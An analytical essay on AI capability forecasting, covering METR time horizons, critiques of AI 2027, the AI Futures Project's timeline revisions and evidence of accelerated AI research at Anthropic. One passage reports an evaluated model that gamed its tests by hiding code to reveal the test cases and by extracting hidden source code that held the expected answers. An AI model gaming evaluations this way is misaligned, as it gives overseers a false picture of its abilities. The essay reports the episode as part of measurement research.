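Suppose the present horizon is one hour and an automated coder needs a horizon of 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Reaching it takes 12.6 doublings, which at 5.5 months each is about 69 months.

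The AI Futures Project's own model is more elaborate. It uses the horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and lets AI speed up AI research along the way. But Kokotajlo's inputs at the start of 2026 included the same doubling time and a requirement of three years, measured at 80 percent success. They had very different support:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Present horizon | Measured, with a wide margin of error |
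| Doubling time | Estimated from measurements, with some judgement about which models to weigh most |
| Required horizon | Judged |

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the present horizon equals 1.2 doublings, or six to seven months at this rate. No measurement limits the error in the horizon required for an automated coder, because nobody has observed such a coder and measured its horizon.

### The 2025 scenario and its critics

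*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an AI company that builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and hands its research over to AI later that year. It presented this as a plausible course of events, though none of its authors had 2027 as their median year.

The sharpest criticism came two months later from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of it concerned superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the 12.6 doublings in the example take 40 months instead of 69. Even infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, so a forecaster who adopts such a curve has set a latest possible date before considering what an automated coder requires.

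The data then available gave little support to such a curve. METR had compared several curves using data from models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. Other sympathetic readers of *AI 2027* distrusted the assumption. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, mentions that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the group's simulation.

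Lifland released a revised model in June 2025. titotal thought it answered some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland conceded that the model was imperfect, but considered it the least bad one available, and argued that publishing it let others inspect its assumptions and improve on them. titotal argued that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching data before people base decisions on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. But titotal had the stronger argument about the curve's shape, because the shape could move the forecast date by years and the forecasters had chosen it mostly by judgement.

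GPT-5, released that August, seemed to support the critics. A commenter on tdo's post read the scenario's superexponential line as reaching an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's. Another pointed out that AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August, but the best score was about 75 percent.

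### The jump that came six months late

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had also thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. In Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. But he thought a single gain from OpenAI's o3 in April might account for the difference. He had expected a large jump from reinforcement learning on a much larger scale and training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but the larger runs had not produced one.

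Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15 percent, and his probability for 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent. He expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would bring it to two weeks around the start of 2028.

The jump came in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at Greenblatt's rate gives just under five hours for that date. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end was above his trend.

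He had reason to revise his view after GPT-5, but he was using one model to tell a slow trend from a fast one, and either trend can include a disappointing release. A reader commenting on his article asked whether he was overreacting to a release that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run.

Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, after seeing more of the trend. Her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

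### A curve that levels off

METR's data also fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that first looks exponential, then straightens and finally levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to the 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In that fit, growth stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025.

METR had rejected sigmoid curves because it saw no sign of slowing. It also warned that when the data cover only the left side of a sigmoid, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues replied that the curve had already passed its midpoint.

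Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the horizons far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But this comparison favours the sigmoid, because they chose it to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, an error of five minutes counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for GPT-5. A curve can therefore score well by fitting the last few models, even if it misses the early ones by a huge factor. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They also cautioned that they had tested every curve on the same data they fitted it to, and that their models had more adjustable parameters than METR's. They wanted only to show that levelling off was plausible.

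The forecast is easy to check because a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The leading models on either side of the June 2025 midpoint, o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, which implies a ceiling of around three and a half hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a result its researcher David Rein discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR added the model to its chart on 19 December, seven weeks before the date on the paper. One noisy estimate might not settle the matter, but the later estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than twice as long.

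Ge and colleagues also fitted a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for its training to reason step by step before answering. They proved that multiplying several such curves, each starting to rise as the previous one flattens, gives growth that looks exponential until the final one flattens. In their fit, the base model's contribution passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the contribution from reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. This model agreed with METR's projection until July 2026, so results from earlier releases could not show which was more accurate.

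At a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about seven hours by July 2026. If the reasoning curve was then halfway up and the base curve nearly flat, the ceiling was at most about 14 hours. By November 2026, Faisal (2026) had reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information's account of METR's latest results, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That measurement would have to be nearly three times too high for the ceiling to hold.

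These failures are evidence against the two fitted curves, but they don't refute the underlying idea that each stretch of exponential growth depends on a new technique, since another technique may have arrived in time. If horizons had stopped at three and a half hours, though, changing the doubling time would not have corrected the forecasts based on them. Scaling the existing methods would have failed to produce an automated coder, so the error would have been in the basic claim rather than the numbers.

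### From late 2029 to mid-2028

When the AI Futures Project published its current model around the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also became about a year and a half earlier.

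Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Putting Kokotajlo's changes into the simple formula, still with a one-hour start, shows how much each contributes:

| Doubling time | Required horizon | Months to threshold |
|---|---|---|
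| 5.5 months | 6,000 hours | 69 |
| 5.5 months | 2,000 hours | 60 |
| 4 months | 6,000 hours | 50 |
| 4 months | 2,000 hours | 44 |

The shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement alone by 9, so the larger change comes from the doubling time, which has better evidence behind it. Together they bring the date forward by 25 months. That is more than Kokotajlo's forecast moved, but his model doesn't start from one hour or hold the doubling time constant.

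Part of the revision came from measuring existing models differently. In January, METR had added longer tasks to its collection and removed flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of its 33 models, mostly within the old margins of error. These small changes still made the overall trend steeper, which Kokotajlo and colleagues listed among their reasons for the revision. New models also stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

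*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, put the growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when Faisal again put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

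The higher rate only partly supports the curve titotal attacked, because a shift from one steady rate to a faster one isn't continuous acceleration. The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

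Kokotajlo and colleagues also compared events with their old scenario and estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrived 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's new date for an automated coder.

### When the tasks run out

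The wide interval for Opus 4.6 was a sign that METR was running out of tasks. METR had few very long ones, and more of those relied on guesses about how long people would take. Once a model succeeds at most of the tasks, they can't show how much further it could go. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, uncertainty in the present horizon alone spreads the formula's dates over more than 14 months. The present horizon was the only input METR measured directly, and it had become nearly as troublesome as the required horizon, which was a matter of judgment.

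In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page also listed recent models without published horizons, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Evaluating a model usually takes one or two weeks, partly because people have to review attempts in which the model may have cheated.

Cheating became a serious problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but counting them as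 successes credits it with work it didn't do.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which depend on judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

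These results make a week-long horizon harder to interpret. METR had long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear goals and automatic scoring. It expected horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a single threshold for automating research could be too high for some parts of that research and too low for others.

Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He converted scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR time horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for the best models as of 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for AI on its internal research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

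A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, or 25 months at the latest rate. But adding 25 months to the AI Futures Project's dates would count much of the gap twice, since the forecasters already require a horizon of a year or more, largely because success on clean tasks overstates what AI can do at work. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap was growing, with OpenAI's internal horizon rising much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. If the gap keeps growing, no fixed horizon requirement will correct for it. But four months of data from one company are too few to establish that the gap is growing, and impossible tasks could hold the internal figures down.

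### New methods in August 2026

By August the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did. If none does, the formula cannot produce a date, however accurate its other inputs are. They also pointed out that disagreements about superexponential growth could still lead to vastly different forecasts.

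They added one method that uses the revenue of AI companies and another that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. They preferred the second. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028.

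This formula's target is less speculative, since a given speed-up at work has a clearer meaning than a year-long benchmark task. But measurements of the present uplift differed widely. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a present uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

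The forecasters also used judgement to set the doubling time. Anthropic's surveys implied that uplift had grown from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

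Each forecaster combined the three methods, using his own weights, and took other evidence into account:

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median for an automated coder | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months closer since April, and Lifland's about half a year. The forecasters were somewhat encouraged that the three methods gave similar dates, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The table's last column is more informative, since Lifland's date for a 90 percent chance came 40 years after Kokotajlo's even though they had the same model and had discussed the same evidence for years.

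By then the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. If the scenario's original schedule were slowed to that pace, a superhuman coder would arrive in the second half of 2027.

### A superhuman researcher in 2027

In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent.

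Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder was also in 2027, but a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone. In August he gave a superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, so his date for that milestone moved about a year closer in three months.

The forecasters inferred from METR's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

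| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much uplift each extra point on Epoch AI's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
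| Exponential projection of the speed-up that workers report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date calls for the most caution. The forecasters ran their old model with many combinations of inputs and discarded every run that did not match the new estimate. The model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, so the surviving runs were extreme ones. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 by November was slower than in a typical surviving run. Most of the other methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late if the loop Erdil doubted turns out to be strong. But the date from the exponential projection may be too early, because workers may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

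Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They could not determine why their model had been wrong. Their possible explanations included different input values and changes to the model itself, so although the error was clearly about timing, it was hard to trace to one number.

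Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought much of the revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had noted that some company researchers expected automated AI research sooner than they themselves did, but had given those claims little weight. That was reasonable because the researchers had a stake in the answer and outsiders couldn't check their claims.

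## The faster progress measured at Anthropic in 2026

METR was then able to check some of those claims from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up research there, and on 5 November they published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited them while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that until then most details about the technology had come from the AI companies themselves.

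METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on its estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, but METR did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. METR took no payment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

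Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check how METR reached them.

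In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) understood METR to imply that the full case was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Twice the earlier pace, within wide limits

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have been surprising.

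The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates of the current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one, are:

| Basis | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

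The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. The index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide how far apart to place an easy task and a hard one. If the scale is too stretched at the top, recent gains look too large. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

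METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so its own scores may be the better guide. Relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have inflated the ratio.

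Mowshowitz pointed out that the results from the public models alone could be read less dramatically, with Claude Mythos as a single jump and the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding the unreleased internal models makes a one-time jump less plausible, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The best score on Epoch AI's original index was already rising almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's baseline falls almost entirely within that faster period, so the doubling at Anthropic may come on top of an earlier speed-up across the field.

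### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to only 1.2 times the old level. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, which is the speed-up Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old level and AI supplied the same share of the increase, the factor would be about 1.2.

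METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

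Another possible cause is the shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, which *METR Time Horizons* had linked to fast progress in January. This shift could have happened even if total compute grew steadily. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each domain of training, but readers can't see how it weighed this evidence.

Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher can write an experiment in an afternoon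 and still wait days for a training run that may produce nothing useful.

The acceleration does not mean that AI can do the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. Owen (2026) also concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that coding agents were speeding up research at the company but performed unevenly. AI can still speed up research greatly by saving researchers time, long before it can replace them.

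### Google's contrary finding

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

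The October finding bears more directly on the pace of progress because it concerns the whole research process. Faster releases alone are weak evidence of faster progress. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were versions of a single generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

Both statements could still be true. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays level. Google's result suggests that a company can automate parts of its research without speeding up the whole by much, so it is risky to assume that every developer is on the path METR described at Anthropic.

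### A higher rate or a missing feedback term

Doubling the rate in a forecast that assumed constant progress would be the right response to METR's estimate if Anthropic had moved to a faster, steady pace. But if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the rate should keep changing, and the forecast needs a term for that feedback.

To compare the two corrections, let *P* be the progress made from now on, measured in years of progress at the old pace, and let *t* be the time in years. Both models start at twice the old pace:

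| Model | Pace of progress | Progress after *t* years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | dP/dt = 2 | P = 2t |
| Feedback | dP/dt = 2 + kP | P = (2/k)(e^(kt) − 1) |

Here *k* is the amount that each further year's worth of progress adds to the pace. When *k* is zero, the second model becomes the first. The values below are illustrative, with 0.2 for weak feedback and 0.69 for strong feedback, at which the pace doubles every year:

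| Time from now | Constant rate | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 3 years | 6.0 | 8.2 | 20.2 |

After one year, weak feedback has produced only a tenth more progress than the constant rate, a difference far too small for METR's method to detect. After three years, strong feedback has produced more than three times as much. A forecaster can't tell which column to use from a single estimate of the current pace. Choosing takes repeated measurements or good evidence about the mechanism, and Anthropic redacted much of that evidence.

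*k* could also be negative. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the pace will fall. At *k* = −0.2, three years would bring only 4.5 years' worth of progress.

If feedback is strong, no single constant rate of progress predicts the right date for every target. A target that is six years away at the old pace arrives in 1.6 years, and one that is twenty years away arrives in 3.0. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate would need 3.7 times the old pace to get the first date right and 6.7 times to get the second.

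Under the amended test, the omission is still a quantitative error because it affects only the pace, though it fits that category awkwardly because the forecaster has to change the formula to correct it. Forecasters whose models already included feedback made a more ordinary mistake. The AI Futures Project's model included AI speeding up research but assigned a very low probability to so large a speed-up by November, so some of its numbers, or the way it combined them, were wrong.

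### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubled progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her argument starts from effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, better methods must account for the whole increase. Suppose they previously supplied half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. They must then improve three times as fast:

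0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If methods supplied two thirds of the growth, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra first gave a range of 2.5 to 3 times, then widened it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in a simple economic formula known as Cobb–Douglas:

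pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. She then allowed for improvements becoming harder to find. Several months of fast progress have already used up some of the easier ones, so the speed-up in labour must now be larger than it was at the start. Her final figure was about tenfold, which she called very uncertain.

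Cotra meant that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This differs from each researcher having the output of a ten-person team, because ten people get in one another's way.

She was surprised by how well her figure matched the staff's own estimate of about 12. The match is weak support because the polls were casual and her answer depends heavily on the assumed formula. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, giving labour and compute equal weights implies that labour has risen about sixfold. With a weight of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, the rise is just under fourfold, and with the weights reversed it is about 21-fold. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If overall progress is only 1.3 times the old pace and methods supplied half of the earlier growth, the equal-weight formula gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6 instead of nine.

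From there she argued that the process could compound, as better AI speeds up researchers further and they produce better AI sooner. Her naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A cruder calculation shows how the date could be so near. At twice the old pace, two years' worth of progress takes one year. If the pace then doubles, the next two years' worth takes six months, and after another doubling it takes three months. If the doublings continued, unlimited progress would fit into two years. titotal's objection to curves of this shape still applies, although METR has since found evidence of a mechanism that could produce such a curve for a while.

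The extrapolation depends on AI's help growing faster than the remaining problems get harder. Cotra's own argument shows that this is demanding. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at more or less its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice the earlier pace, and it has to increase by more than that for progress to compound.

It also depends on researchers having enough compute to test their ideas. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, more labour always helps, even if compute never grows. In practice, researchers may come to have more ideas than training runs to test them with, and then faster thinking would add little. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence in Cotra's favour, but Anthropic redacted the details.

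The estimate of doubled progress is for the kind of well-specified tasks that METR measured, while choosing a research direction often means deciding what the task should be. If AI improves much more slowly at making such choices, they will take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit the overall speed-up.

### Who could have seen it coming

Some of the evidence was available months earlier. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. It also thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk.

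In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

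The factor of 2 mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November the company said it might be about to meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

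Outside forecasters had much less information. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation. An outsider could therefore have known by late September that 1.3 was probably too low, but only by trusting Anthropic's account of its own research.

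## The move from pre-training to reinforcement learning

A year before the acceleration at Anthropic began, many people in the field thought AI progress was slowing. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

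The loss figures OpenAI published two years later suggest that the reports were right that improvement had slowed. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o, which came out 14 months later. But the steep fall that Cotra and Denain found in 2026 suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up for a while, since a broken scaling law would be unlikely to start working again.

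OpenAI had shown another way to improve models before those reports appeared. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. o1 has the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o, but according to The Rupture Brief it scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's original version of the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. At 6 points a year, o1's lead of 15.5 points would have taken more than two and a half years, but the full version of o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o.

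Anyone who expected AI progress in general to slow because the large models had disappointed was therefore badly wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more careful. In December 2024, writing with a colleague, they called it premature to declare model scaling dead, and expected the new approach to help most in areas such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. Six months earlier they had argued that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, and that scaling alone had virtually no chance of producing general intelligence. o1 fits that argument about as well as it fits the scaling picture, because its score rose for reasons other than better text prediction.

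The move to reinforcement learning corrected the scaling picture without replacing it. More compute still made models more capable, but some of that compute now went into reinforcement learning, which forecasts based on pre-training had left out. How this changes the forecast dates depends on how much compute reinforcement learning comes to require.

### What a month-long task might cost

Christiano had worried about that expense a year before o1. He told Patel in *Preventing an AI takeover* that next-word prediction gives very rich feedback, because the model guesses every word in a text and is corrected each time. If a developer instead wants a model to spend a month in a job and learn everything a person would learn about doing it well, each month of work yields something like one lesson. In the worst case Christiano considered, training costs would grow in proportion to the length of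 the task, and he found this "quite plausible". He granted that a language model that reads very long texts learns some of the same skill, because a month of context also helps it predict the next word.

Cotra's biological anchors model had already made training compute proportional to task length, through a term called the effective horizon length. Moving from a one-hour task to a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, would multiply the compute needed by 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows that much in four years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, and in a little over two years at the 10.7-fold growth Alexander reported.

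Christiano introduced this as a qualitative consideration, but if the cost is proportional, it amounts to a delay of a few years. Steeper curves change the answer:

| How cost grows with task length | Cost of a 170-hour task relative to a one-hour task | Delay at 3.6× a year | Delay at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 170× | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |
| With the square of length | 29,000× | 8.0 years | 4.3 years |
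| With the cube of length | 4.9 million× | 12.0 years | 6.5 years |
| Doubling with every extra ten hours | 120,000× | 9.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Doubling with every extra hour | 10⁵¹× | 91 years | 49 years |

If the compute required grows with the square or cube of task length, progress is still only delayed. If it doubles with every extra hour, nobody could assemble enough, and the scaling picture would be wrong in its basic claim. Doubling every ten hours looks milder than cubic growth over a month, but it would multiply the compute needed for a year-long task by 10⁶⁰. A forecaster who had measured only tasks of up to a month could easily mistake this exponential growth for cubic growth.

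The way reinforcement learning gives feedback could produce a steep curve. Sutskever described this feedback to Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest version, the model takes thousands of steps, a grader scores only the final result, and the training program applies that score to every step, so the model learns nothing until it produces a result.

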